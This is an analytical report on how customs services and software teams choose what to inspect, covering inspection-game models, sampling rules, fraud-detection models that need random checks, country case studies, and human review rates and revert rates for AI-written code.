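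Customs should inspect all groups of shippers at the same rate if smugglers can move freely between them, and concentrate on the riskiest groups if moving is too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile. It should consider how hard it is to get into the trusted group, as well as how much smuggling it has found there so far. A trusted-trader program that is slow to expel members who break the rules makes joining more worthwhile for smugglers, so it needs more random checks.

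Penalties bring the best inspection rates closer together. If a caught smuggler also loses four times the value of a successful shipment, even a small difference between the two rates makes moving worthwhile. At a moving cost of 40 percent, the best rates are about 12 percent for flagged shipments and 4 percent for trusted ones, compared with 41 and 1 percent without the penalty.

*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) solves this kind of game for any number of sites. It ranks the sites by how much the violator would gain at each one if nobody inspected it. A small budget goes entirely to the highest-ranked site. With a larger budget, the inspector adds the second site once inspection has made the first no more attractive than the second, and so on down the list. The violator expects the same gain at every inspected site and no more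 than that at the others. If the budget is large enough to reduce the gain to zero everywhere, the violator gains nothing by breaking the rules.

A larger budget can leave the inspector worse off. Deutsch and colleagues compare this with Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow traffic. In their example with a moving cost of 40 percent and no extra penalty, 3,900 examinations let officers check 39 percent of flagged shipments and no trusted ones. Smugglers keep using flagged shipments because moving would cost slightly more than it saved, so officers catch 39 percent of smuggling. With 4,100 examinations, in equilibrium, officers check about 40 percent of flagged shipments and 0.1 percent of trusted ones, but 90 percent of smuggling is in the trusted group, so they catch only 4.1 percent overall. Smugglers still earn slightly less than before, because most of them now pay to move.

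Such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, because smugglers have different costs and do not know the exact rates. The drop also depends on both sides choosing at the same time. If customs could commit to fixed rates in advance, it could use all 5,000 examinations to check just under 41 percent of flagged shipments and just over 1 percent of trusted ones. Smugglers would then do slightly better by staying in the flagged group, and officers would catch about 41 percent of them.

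That commitment would be hard to keep. Random checks of trusted shipments would find almost nothing, so managers would be tempted to move the officers to flagged shipments, where they could raise the catch to 50 percent. Once smugglers noticed, they would switch to trusted shipments. This is a strong reason to require a minimum level of random checks and to judge those checks by more than the number of seizures.

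Deutsch and colleagues also consider limits on how much inspection each site can receive. If a site's limit is too low, it can remain the most attractive place to break the rules however much inspection other sites receive. Crowded land crossings where CBP has no space for imaging machines could remain attractive to drug smugglers for this reason.

### The square-root rule

In 2009, a mathematical result about airport security gave a different reason not to concentrate all checks on the riskiest group. Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considered how to find one guilty person in a large population. The simplest version makes these assumptions:

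- Exactly one person is guilty, and the government knows each person's probability of being that person.
- A check always reveals guilt.
- People pass through checkpoints repeatedly, and officers do not know whom they have already checked.
- The aim is to find the guilty person with the fewest checks on average.

If person *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of being guilty and receives a share *q*ᵢ of the checks, the average number needed is:

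average number of checks = sum of *p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ over all people

The average number of checks is smallest when *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ. Someone nine times as likely to be guilty should therefore get three times as many checks. If checks were instead proportional to *p*ᵢ, so that this person got nine times as many, every term in the sum would equal 1 and the average would equal the size of the population, as with random selection, because officers would waste checks on the same innocent people.

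To apply this to cargo, suppose each of the 100,000 monthly shipments comes from a different company, and one company smuggles something in every shipment it sends. There is a 50% chance that the smuggler is one of the 10,000 flagged companies, so each flagged company is nine times as likely to be the smuggler as each of the 90,000 trusted companies. Officers can again examine 5,000 shipments a month.

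| How officers divide the examinations | Flagged companies examined each month | Trusted companies examined each month | Average time to catch the smuggler | Chance of a catch in the first month | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5 percent | 5 percent | 20 months | 5 percent | 46 percent |
| Square root of risk | 12.5 percent | 4.2 percent | 16 months | 8 percent | 60 percent |
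| Proportional to risk | 25 percent | 2.8 percent | 20 months | 14 percent | 63 percent |
| Flagged companies only | 50 percent | None | No limit, since a trusted smuggler is never caught | 25 percent | 50 percent |

The square-root rule gives the shortest average time to a catch, but not the best chance of a catch in the first month or the first year. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected to minimizing average time because airport security has to stop an attacker before the flight, and catching them on a later trip is too late. With only one chance and reliable probabilities, the best method is to check the people with the highest risk.

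Meng's example has 880 travelers and enough staff to check 220. The attacker escapes 75 percent of the time if staff choose at random, 33.75 percent under the square-root rule, and 15 percent if they check the 220 riskiest people. As the number of chances to catch the attacker grows, the method with the lowest probability of escape approaches uniform selection. Meng also corrected a formula in Press's 2010 follow-up article that could give someone a probability of being checked above 1. Under the corrected rule, officers check the riskiest people every time if there are enough staff, and divide the remaining checks among everyone else in proportion to the square root of their risk.

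Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, extended Press's work to 16 situations, which differ in whether officers can put the items in order, always recognize the threat, avoid picking the same item twice, and remember earlier results. In one example, customs knows that one of the 5,000 containers on a ship holds something illegal. If workers can unload all the containers first and a search always finds the goods, officers should search the containers from most to least risky. If a search can miss the goods, officers should lower their estimate of the probability that a container holds them after each search that finds nothing, then search where a find is most likely, even if that means searching the same container again.

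The square-root rule applies when officers cannot control the order of checks and may check the same item repeatedly. If officers recognize the threat during a check with probability *s*ᵢ, the share of checks should be proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ. With the same *p*ᵢ, a threat that officers recognize a quarter as often should get twice as many checks. Hoogstrate and Klaassen also show that people who pass a checkpoint more often should face a lower chance of a check each time. For cargo, suppose one company sends ten times as many shipments as another and is equally likely to be the smuggler. Each of its shipments should be a tenth as likely to be examined, so that both companies get the same number of examinations.

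None of these results accounts for adaptation, because the probabilities stay the same whatever officers do. Meng noted that terrorists might exploit any method that does not treat everyone equally. In the inspection game, the square-root rates of 12.5 and 4.2 percent would be right only if moving to the trusted group cost a smuggler about 8 percent of a successful shipment's value. The square-root rule is still safer than concentrating on flagged companies, because it subjects every company to checks.

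### How many inspections would deter an attack?

Customs would much rather deter an attempt to smuggle a nuclear weapon than rely on finding the weapon. Bier and Haphuriwat (2011), in *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect*, modeled deterrence as a game in which the government first announces how many containers it will inspect and how it will retaliate, and attackers then decide whether to try. The model covers several kinds of threat, including nuclear bombs, dirty bombs and assault rifles. The CORE project's review of the paper lists the model's inputs as the number of attackers, the damage, the cost of an inspection, the cost of an attempt, the cost of retaliation to the attacker, and the probability of detection. According to the review, the paper gives no numerical estimates for inputs such as detection rates and the cost of retaliation.

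The estimates below appear in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, which reused them from a related model by Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis, *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*.

| Input | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Containers a year | 12 million | 10 million to 16 million |
| Damage from a successful attack, *v* | $3 trillion | $500 billion to $10 trillion |
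| Cost to the government of one inspection | $30 | $20 to $50 |
| Cost to the attacker of getting and smuggling a weapon, *a* | $500 million to $1 billion | $2 million to $5 billion |
| Cost to the attacker of retaliation after a success, *R* | $2.98 trillion | $500 billion to $10 trillion |
| Cost to the attacker of retaliation after a failure, *F* | $0 or $50 billion | $0 to $10 trillion |
| Chance that an inspection finds the weapon, *d* | 50 to 100 percent | 0 to 100 percent |

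The model treats each dollar of damage as a dollar of gain to the attacker. For a single weapon, an attempt is not worthwhile if the government inspects at least this share of containers:

share to inspect = (*v* − *R* − *a*) / (*d* × (*v* − *R* + *F*))

The next table shows the formula's results for an attacker's cost of $1 billion. A result above 100 percent means that even inspecting every container would not deter the attacker.

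| Retaliation the attacker expects | If inspections always find the weapon | If they find it 80 percent of the time | If they find it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97 percent | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| $2.98 trillion after a success | 95 percent | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| The same, plus $50 billion after a failure | 27 percent | 34 percent | 54 percent |

Punishing a failed attempt has such a large effect because inspections mostly produce failed attempts. But *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats* adds a later stage in which the government can decide not to carry out its threat. It will retaliate only if doing so would hurt it less than backing down from the threat. When there was no penalty for a failed attempt and attackers did not believe the government would retaliate after a successful one, the required inspection level was always 100 percent.

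The exact percentages are not very reliable because they depend on the $20 billion difference between two guesses, that the attacker would gain $3 trillion and that retaliation would cost the attacker $2.98 trillion. If retaliation cost $2.9 trillion, the 27 percent in the table would rise to 66 percent. If it cost $3 trillion, the government would not need to inspect any containers. The general conclusion that partial inspection must be backed by a credible threat of retaliation is more reliable.

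The model also assumes that an attacker who is not deterred will certainly attack. On that assumption, if inspections found 80 percent of weapons, inspecting every container would be worthwhile at up to $200,000 each. If there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone was able and willing to attack, the limit would be $200. The model is therefore more useful for comparing inspection with retaliation than for deciding how much to spend on either.

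### When one success is enough

An ordinary smuggler has to succeed repeatedly, so even a small risk on each shipment can ruin the business, but someone with a nuclear weapon may need to succeed only once. A 5 percent chance of inspection would catch almost half of the smugglers who ship once a month within a year, but it would leave the nuclear attacker at least a 95 percent chance of getting the weapon through. The threat of prison is also unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to die, although it may deter the people who provide money or materials.

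An essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that random spot checks could still deter a nuclear attack, because a terrorist group would need enormous resources to get a weapon and might not risk losing it. This is plausible if the group is very cautious or greatly overestimates the chance of a check, but less convincing if it knows the odds. Random imaging at CBP's current rate of about 2 percent would give only a 1.6 percent chance of finding the weapon, even if officers recognized 80 percent of weapons in the images. Under the estimates above, and assuming retaliation after a successful attack, that chance would deter the group only if a failed attempt cost it nearly $1.2 trillion.

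A smaller deterrent effect might still justify a cheap check. In *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, Merrick and McLay (2010) estimated how large that effect would have to be for radiation portal monitors. Their main case was a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. They assumed $40 billion in damage from an attack, a 10 percent chance of an attempt over ten years, a cost of $6 to put a container through a monitor, and $600 for a further inspection, including delays. If attackers ignored the monitors, the expected cost per container was $16 with them and $10 without. The monitors were worth their cost only if removing them would make an attempt at least 60 percent more likely.

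The 60 percent threshold is useful because officials only have to judge whether the deterrent effect is above or below it, not estimate the effect exactly. The threshold would be lower for a more damaging attack.

In this calculation, inspecting a container was not worth the cost even after an alarm, so the monitors paid for themselves only by deterring attackers. Harmless radioactive goods caused so many false alarms that the chance of a real threat behind any one alarm was only about 1 in 60 million. The expected damage per alarm was about $320, less than the $600 cost of an inspection. But if officers ignored the alarms and attackers found out, the monitors would no longer deter anyone. If an attack would cause $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage per alarm would rise to about $8,000, which would make inspections worthwhile and the threat of discovery believable.

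## What happened where customs services changed how much they inspect or how they choose?

Customs officers in Albania physically inspected 42 percent of import shipments in 2007 and 12 percent in 2012. Albania wanted to join the European Union, which expected it to manage its borders better and gave it money and technical help. Albanian customs introduced software that predicted which shipments were likely to break the rules. Officers concentrated on those and often checked only the documents of the rest.

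### Fewer inspections in Albania

Fernandes, Hillberry and Mendoza Alcántara (2021) found in *Trade Effects of Customs Reform* that reducing inspections significantly increased imports. Customs had relaxed its checks on companies with good records, whose trade may have been growing anyway, so they estimated the effect using only the part of the change in inspections that was close to random.

The effect was modest. In a 2015 working paper, also called *Trade effects of customs reform*, the same researchers estimated that when the chance of inspection fell below 50 percent, the median time in customs fell by 7 percent and the value of imports rose by 7 percent. *Does trade facilitation facilitate trade?*, Fernandes's summary of that paper for the World Bank, equates the overall effect on imports to a tariff cut of 0.36 percentage points. Companies saved about $12 million in 2012, or $4.33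 per Albanian.

In the 2015 version of the study, the researchers attributed the growth in imports to shorter and more predictable clearance times, but in the published version they found that the effect barely depended on the length or predictability of clearance times. The later result is probably more reliable, and it suggests that inspections discourage trade in some other way, perhaps through unloading fees, damaged goods or bribes. If so, a quick scan that leaves the container closed might discourage trade much less than a search.

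Fernandes and colleagues found no compelling evidence that importers evaded more tax after inspections fell. Revenue from tariffs and other border taxes rose in direct proportion to the declared value of imports. If many importers had started misclassifying their goods as types taxed at lower rates, revenue would have grown more slowly than declared value. But an importer who declares half the true price lowers both revenue and declared value, so this comparison could miss undervaluation.

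The researchers also pointed out that most of Albania's imports are tariff-free, so importers have less to gain from lying. Albania's experience is therefore good evidence that a country with low tariffs can cut inspections by about 70 percent without an obvious loss of revenue. It is weaker evidence for countries with high tariffs, and weakest for drugs or weapons.

### Importers with little or no record

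In Albania, imports grew most in the kinds of trade that customs saw least often. Hillberry, Karabay and Tan (2022), in *Risk management in border inspection*, suggest why such trade might be especially sensitive to inspections. They found that customs inspected infrequent shipments at higher rates than otherwise similar ones, and argued that it does so because it is unsure how risky they are.

If an importer has sent 1,000 shipments and officers found violations in 20, its risk is about 2 percent. A new importer with one clean shipment is harder to judge, because its risk might be almost zero or 30 percent. A cautious officer may inspect the newcomer more often even if the best guess for both is 2 percent. Hillberry and colleagues expect this kind of uncertainty to matter most in developing countries without advanced software. They used a model to explore how better information technology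 would change inspections and compliance.

Australia once inspected every consignment of imported plant products, which gave it much better information about them. *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?* (Lane, Arthur and colleagues, 2017) reports that inspectors checked 4,623 consignments of cashews over four years and found contamination, such as pests, in 59. That is about 78 inspections per find, compared with about 2 for kiwi fruit.

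The Australian government then moved cashews and several other low-risk products to a continuous sampling plan. Under such a plan, inspectors check every consignment until a run of them is clean, then check only a share, and return to full inspection if problems reappear. Lane and colleagues cite earlier research in which this plan missed less contamination than random sampling and needed fewer inspections per find.

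Past inspection results also predicted future ones well. Lane and colleagues used about 48,300 fruit inspections from 2007 to 2011 to rank imports by how often inspectors had found regulated pests the year before. A contaminated consignment ranked above a clean one 90 to 94 percent of the time. Ranking by past paperwork failures was right 74 to 82 percent of the time. Much of this accuracy came from stable differences between products, and results varied considerably when the researchers compared suppliers of the same product.

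Conditions in this case favored targeting because inspectors had checked everything before they became selective, and because pests, unlike smugglers, do not switch to suppliers with better records to avoid inspection.

### Why a model goes blind to new fraud

A machine-learning model learns from past customs declarations, the forms on which importers describe their goods. It finds features that distinguish fraudulent declarations from honest ones, such as an unusually low price per kilogram. But customs knows whether a declaration was fraudulent only if officers inspected the goods. If the model also selects which goods officers inspect, its selections determine what data it can learn from next.

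If the model overestimates the risk of a group of importers, officers inspect their shipments and find little, and the next version of the model corrects the estimate. But officers never inspect a group whose risk the model underestimates, so that mistake can last indefinitely, and inspecting more shipments from the groups it already suspects does not correct it.

Suppose customs receives 10,000 declarations a week and can inspect 1,000:

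| Group | Declarations a week | Fraud rate the model expects | True fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risky importers | 1,000 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| New importers | 1,000 | 2 percent | 20 percent |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 2 percent | 2 percent |

If officers inspect only the known risky importers, they find 100 frauds a week and never learn about the newcomers. If they set aside 100 inspections for declarations picked at random from those the model did not select, they find about 94 frauds a week. About 11 of the random inspections fall on newcomers, and about 2 of those reveal fraud. After ten weeks, officers have found about 22 frauds in 110 inspections of newcomers, enough to show that the model was badly wrong about them. Once the model assigns the other 900 inspections to newcomers, officers find about 183 frauds a week.

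*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studied the same problem for insurers, which usually investigate the most suspicious claims. It showed that an insurer can update its model with the usual formulas even though it did not choose the claims at random. In the paper's simulations, however, a model that always chose the most suspicious claims could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims were investigated. The model did learn the pattern when the chance of investigation was proportional to the predicted risk. Under that rule, a claim with a predicted risk of 10 percent is ten times as likely to be investigated as one with 1 percent, but either may be chosen.

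### Setting aside some inspections for learning

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, tested this remedy on import records from three African countries, which they called M, N and T for confidentiality. Customs there had inspected nearly every import, so the researchers knew which declarations were fraudulent, including those a selective system would have ignored. They simulated several years of inspections in these steps:

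1. Train a model called DATE on one month of declarations and their inspection results.
2. Each week, have the model estimate how likely each new declaration is to be fraudulent and how much extra tax an inspection would bring in.
3. Give 90 percent of the week's inspections to the most suspicious declarations.
4. Give the other 10 percent to declarations chosen at random or because the model is unsure about them.
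5. Reveal the results for the chosen declarations only, add them to the training data and retrain the model.

The simulated inspection rate started at 100 percent and fell by 10 percentage points a week until it reached 10 percent. From then on, the inspections set aside for learning covered 1 percent of all imports.

The next table shows the extra tax the system collected, as a percentage of what a perfect system could have collected with the same number of inspections. The figures are averages over 13 weeks.

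| Data | Fraud rate | Suspicious declarations only | With 10 percent of inspections at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country M, 2013 to 2016 | 1.6 percent | 59.6 percent | 61.5 percent |
| Country N, 2013 to 2017 | 4.1 percent | 83.2 percent | 84.0 percent |
| Country T, 2015 to 2019 | 8.2 percent | 15.6 percent | 56.7 percent |
| Artificial data, one year | 7.6 percent | 30.3 percent | 29.1 percent |

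Random inspections made a very large difference in country T and almost none in countries M and N. They slightly reduced revenue in the artificial data, which may have covered too short a period for the extra learning to raise it. Trade in country T had changed a great deal. For one group of goods, two countries supplied most of the imports in 2015, but a third became the main source from 2017. A model that kept selecting familiar importers for inspection had little chance to learn about such changes.

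Over the five years, the two systems made the same number of inspections in country T, about 411,000 each. The system that inspected only suspicious declarations checked goods from 1,392 importers. The other system checked goods from about 8,700 importers in its random inspections alone. The fraud rates Kim and colleagues give for each part of the two selections imply that the system with random inspections found about 115,000 frauds and the other about 48,000.

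One importer in the records had made 59 transactions since January 2015 without a simulated inspection, and eight of them were fraudulent. In August 2017, a set-aside inspection found a fraud worth only $71 in extra tax. The model then rated this importer as riskier and caught later frauds, including one worth $2,387. The researchers found that the mixed system inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional fraud, while the system without set-aside inspections inspected only 74 of them.

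Kim and colleagues also tried choosing the set-aside declarations more cleverly. Their method favored declarations that differed from each other, might bring in a lot of tax, and had a fraud score near 50 percent, where the model was least sure. It gave each declaration this weight for uncertainty:

weight = 1 − 1.8 × |fraud score − 0.5|

A declaration with a score of 50 percent gets a weight of 1, and one with a score of 0 or 100 percent gets 0.1, so the method still gives some weight to declarations the model is confident about. In country T, this weighting raised the revenue figure only from 56.7 to 57.6 percent. Most of the benefit came simply from inspecting some unfamiliar declarations, and Kim and colleagues advised customs services to start with a simple method.

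### How many inspections to set aside

The best share to set aside for learning varies by country. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, added a fourth African country, C, and tried shares from zero to 100 percent in steps of 10 points. They used a simpler model and chose the set-aside declarations at random. They also built ADAPT, a system that adjusts the share each week. It sets a range of possible shares by measuring how much new declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks, then favors shares that have worked well before.

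The table gives the extra tax collected in the last six months of each simulation, again as a percentage of the maximum.

| Country | Best random share | No random inspections | Best fixed share | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 percent | 29 percent | 38 percent | 37 percent |
| T | 10 percent | 11 percent | 64 percent | 57 percent |
| M | None | 97 percent | 97 percent | 89 percent |
| N | None | 78 percent | 78 percent | 75 percent |

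Without random inspections, the model for country T had become almost useless. In the last six months, the declarations it chose were fraudulent slightly less often than declarations picked at random (a lift of about 1). A short trial could be misleading. In country C, inspecting only suspicious declarations worked best until 2018, when setting aside 20 percent of inspections began to work better.

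The best fixed share is a generous standard because Mai and colleagues identified it after seeing the results, while a customs service would have to choose its share in advance. ADAPT is a fairer test. It collected far more than pure targeting in country T, somewhat more in C and somewhat less in M and N. A service that doesn't know whether its trade is changing might reasonably accept the smaller losses in M and N to avoid a collapse like the one in T.

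The difference was clearest for new importers. In country T, ADAPT collected 13.2 percent of the possible revenue from them, compared with 1.1 percent without random inspections. In country C after 2018, it collected 39.5 percent, compared with 34.6 percent without random inspections.

These studies are strong evidence that a model can deteriorate when it selects its own training data, but they only simulated inspections using old records. The importers in those records faced nearly full inspection. If customs had inspected only a tenth of shipments, importers might have noticed and changed their behavior, so the simulations may understate how quickly fraud would move to trusted shipments.

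The remedy also depends on fraud being fairly common. In country T, the roughly 41,000 set-aside inspections found about 2,400 frauds, enough to train a model. These inspections would have revealed almost nothing about nuclear weapons, like the random sample that CBP planned for 2006.

There is less evidence from live use. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reported in 2020 that a pilot of DATE at two Nigerian ports detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. If efficiency means frauds found per inspection, this is possible only if no more than 1 in 40 shipments was fraudulent. Kim and colleagues, who developed DATE, later wrote that they had learned from piloting it that changes in trade could be "fatal to the model performance". A model's high success rate at the start of a pilot is therefore a poor guide to its performance years later.

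Korea's customs selection system uses random selection alongside written rules and AI, according to slides published by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum.

*GraphFC* (2023) describes another approach, a model that learns from the declarations of uninspected shipments as well as the much smaller number with known inspection results. This can help if a new importer's declarations resemble those of known fraudsters. It is less likely to help with a new kind of fraud in which the declaration looks ordinary, because only an inspection would reveal the fraud.

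### When inspections give the wrong answer

All these methods depend on inspections revealing the truth. In Madagascar's main port, corruption prevented this for some declarations. Official rules required customs to assign declarations to inspectors at random, and *Corruption in Customs* (2021) identified manipulation by looking for departures from random assignment. Declarations with manipulated assignments had a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors judged them fraudulent less often and cleared them faster. When customs had a third party assign inspectors, a new form of manipulation appeared.

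A model trained on these results could learn to classify some of the riskiest declarations as safe. Selecting shipments at random would not fix this if a corrupt inspector still decided what to record. Customs would also need to prevent manipulation of which inspector is assigned and have someone else recheck some results.

Even honest inspectors can miss fraud if they use the wrong method. Davies, McNabb and Palanský (2024) used records of individual transactions to study the introduction of cargo scanners in Uganda, and their estimates suggest that scanners reduced the undercounting of goods. Scanners can also help find goods misdescribed as a lower-taxed type, but they cannot show that a declared price is too low. This is a serious limit because undervaluation is the most common kind of customs fraud, according to *GraphFC*. Even if customs scanned every container, it would still need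 documents and price data to detect undervaluation.

### Pakistan's trial of two scoring systems

In January 2026, Pakistan's Federal Board of Revenue, which runs its customs service, began a randomized trial to help decide whether to buy new risk-scoring software. *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan* (Best, Dobermann and Hayat, 2026) describes the design. The existing system labels each declaration red, yellow or green, for high, medium or low risk, and the label determines how closely officers check the documents and goods.

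The first part of the trial compares the accuracy of the two systems by having both score the same declarations. The researchers then choose 8,400 at random from within each color and range of scores and send them all for a full check of documents and goods. Officers are not supposed to know the original risk rating. The researchers measure risk by the gap between what the importer declared and what officers assessed.

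The second part tests whether more information helps officers. Of 96 officers, 48 chosen at random can see the new system's ratings and its predictions of false prices, origins or types of goods, while the other 48 work as before. This measures a score's usefulness separately from its accuracy, since officers may ignore an accurate warning.

The two parts of the plan could interfere with each other. The fully checked declarations are divided about equally between two groups of officers, and only one group sees the new system's predictions. An officer who sees a predicted false price may look harder for one, or accept the software's estimate as the right price. Either would make the new system seem more accurate than it is. The fairest comparison would use only the roughly 4,200 declarations checked by officers who could not see the predictions. If 5 percent of those had serious errors, there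 would be about 210, enough to estimate the share each system flagged to within about 7 percentage points. A comparison that precise would detect a large difference between the systems but could miss a small one.

The trial was due to end on March 31, 2026, and its registration listed no results in April. Even if the new system performs better, about 60 days of data cannot show whether it will keep its advantage as trade changes. The full checks would be most valuable if Pakistan continued them on a smaller scale after the trial.

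### Parcels entering the European Union

By number of items, online shopping has created a much larger inspection problem than container shipping. In 2024, 4.6 billion small packages entered the EU, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026). The number had doubled every year since 2022, and in July 2025 it was 36 percent higher than a year earlier. Small consignments made up 97 percent of shipments in 2025.

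Customs controls increased too, but more slowly than imports. If the number of checks stays the same while parcels double each year, the share of parcels checked falls by three-quarters in two years. Checking 1 percent of the 2024 parcels for five minutes each would take about 3.8 million hours, or the work of roughly 2,000 full-time officers.

In an EU-wide operation, customs and product safety authorities checked 20,000 toys and small electronics sent directly to consumers. More than half did not meet EU product standards. Laboratories tested a selection and found 84 percent of those items dangerous. The EU receives almost 180 parcels a second, so 20,000 arrive in less than two minutes.

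These failure rates may not apply to the average parcel. The European Commission did not explain in its announcement how officers chose the 20,000 products or which ones they sent to laboratories. If officers concentrated on sellers with bad records, the failure rate among all toys and small electronics could be much lower. The operation also covered only two kinds of product, so its results cannot support the Commission's broader claim that most goods bought online break the rules.

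The 84 percent figure needs even more caution, because officers may have sent the most suspicious products for testing. If laboratories tested 1,000 of the 20,000 products, for example, they would have found 840 dangerous ones, or 4.2 percent of the total. The true share could be higher, since some untested products were probably dangerous too, but nobody could calculate it without knowing how officers chose which products to test.

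The operation does suggest that ordinary controls miss a lot. In 2024, EU customs refused an average of 13 items for every million products released. If 1 percent of products broke the rules, or 10,000 in every million, customs would be stopping roughly 1 in 770 of them.

Part of the EU's response is a customs reform that will make online platforms and sellers the official importers, so that responsibility no longer falls on individual buyers and carriers. This could prevent more violations than opening parcels if platforms risk losing money or market access when their sellers break the rules. Customs would still need to check whether platforms were complying, but could do so without inspecting most parcels. A random sample of 1,000 could estimate the share that broke the rules to within about 3 percentage points, whether the EU received 4.6 million parcels or 4.6 billion.

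## How is AI-produced work chosen for human review, and what do the results show?

Most of the evidence comes from software, because AI now writes code faster than people can check it. A programmer usually submits a change to a shared program as a pull request, which others can read and comment on before someone merges it into the main code. If the change causes trouble, a programmer can revert it, which restores the earlier version. AI agents can now write a change, test it and open the pull request. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that changes per developer at Meta rose 51 percent in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the rise. Over the same period, the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell.

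### How much AI-written code people review

Most pull requests that AI agents open on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, show no sign that a person read them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 such requests in fairly popular projects, then compared AI-written and human-written requests in the projects that had both.

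| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61 percent | 29 percent | 35 percent |
| Review by AI only | 23 percent | 41 percent | 35 percent |
| Review by at least one person | 16 percent | 30 percent | 31 percent |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing almost the same share of AI-written requests as human-written ones. The 16 percent figure therefore seems to be due more to which projects use agents heavily than to people neglecting AI-written code in particular.

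About 26 percent of human comments on the AI-written requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a command to fix an error, compared with under 2 percent on the human-written ones. Many of the remaining comments were only "thanks" or "done", so the share of requests that someone examined critically must be lower than 30 percent. However, a developer who asked an agent for a change may read the result closely and merge it without leaving a review. The study also counted requests that nobody merged.

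Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers only merged requests. Of 230 that agents wrote in May and early June 2026, 44 percent had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and that share ranged from about 13 percent for the agent Cursor to 67 percent for Claude Code.

Private companies may be moving the same way. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), based on two years of data from 22,000 developers on the company's own platform, found that 31 percent more pull requests were merged without any review. If that figure is a count, the share merged without review may have changed little, because developers also completed 34 percent more tasks. The median review took five times as long as before. AI-written code may also need more discussion when people review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent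 more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

### What happened to the code afterwards

If AI-written code were much worse than human-written code, programmers should have to revert it more often. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *Not All Agents Are Equal* by following merged pull requests for 90 days.

| Who wrote the change | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
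| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1 percent |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5 percent |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4 percent |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5 percent |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5 percent |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5 percent |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. AI-written changes were also less likely than human-written ones to contain patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written into the code (2.9 percent versus 4.6 percent).

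Codex had the fewest reverts even though only 5.4 percent of its requests had any recorded review, compared with 51.2 percent for Copilot. Review may still have been useful, because developers chose which agent to use for each task and may have given Codex the simpler ones or reviewed the changes that worried them.

The rates are rough. Kraishan searched later changes to the same file for messages that mentioned a revert. This method could count the reversal of somebody else's work, and it would miss a faulty change that a programmer rewrote instead of reverting. The data also end in July 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

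Developers revert code only after someone notices a problem, so code with a low revert rate can still have defects. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated quality checker on 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and developers had merged. Most of the problems the fixes introduced were poor coding practices. Bugs were less frequent but often severe, and the study concluded that a merge is not reliable evidence of quality.

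Faros reports much worse results, with incidents per pull request more than tripling. Kraishan's study is better evidence on whether AI-written code is worse, because it compares agents with people over the same months and partly in the same projects. Faros measured a trend across whole companies, where other things were changing too, which may include the size of each change. At Meta, the lines of code per human-submitted change doubled in a year, and a larger change has more chances to break something.

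### Scoring code changes for risk

Meta began scoring changes before agents wrote much of its code. In busy periods such as Black Friday, when a fault would affect many users and few engineers were on duty to fix it, the company used to freeze its code. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe a score that let Meta hold back only the riskiest changes. They trained it in these steps:

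1. Experts traced each severe incident to the change that had caused it, if there was one.
2. The researchers collected 855,282 changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and marked the 1,981 (0.23 percent) that had caused an incident.
3. They adjusted the training data to five harmless changes for each harmful one, because a model trained on the original mix could do well by calling everything harmless.
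4. They trained a language model to read a change's title, test plan and code and to predict 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The risk score is the probability that the model gives to 1.
5. Meta could then rank new changes by score and hold back the top 5, 10 or 50 percent, depending on how cautious it wanted to be.

The developer of a blocked change could wait for the freeze to end, make the change less risky, or ask a manager for an exception.

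Abreu and colleagues compared the language model with a simpler formula that Meta was already using. The formula used about a dozen facts, including how many files a change touched, how experienced its author was and whether the same file had been involved in an earlier incident. They tested both on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. The last two columns below are derived from their results.

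| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by the formula | Incidents caught by the best language model | Lift of the language model | Changes held back per incident caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 18.7 percent | 26.2 percent | 5.2 | 113 |
| 10 percent | 27.9 percent | 42.3 percent | 4.2 | 140 |
| 50 percent | 84.6 percent | 88.5 percent | 1.8 | 335 |

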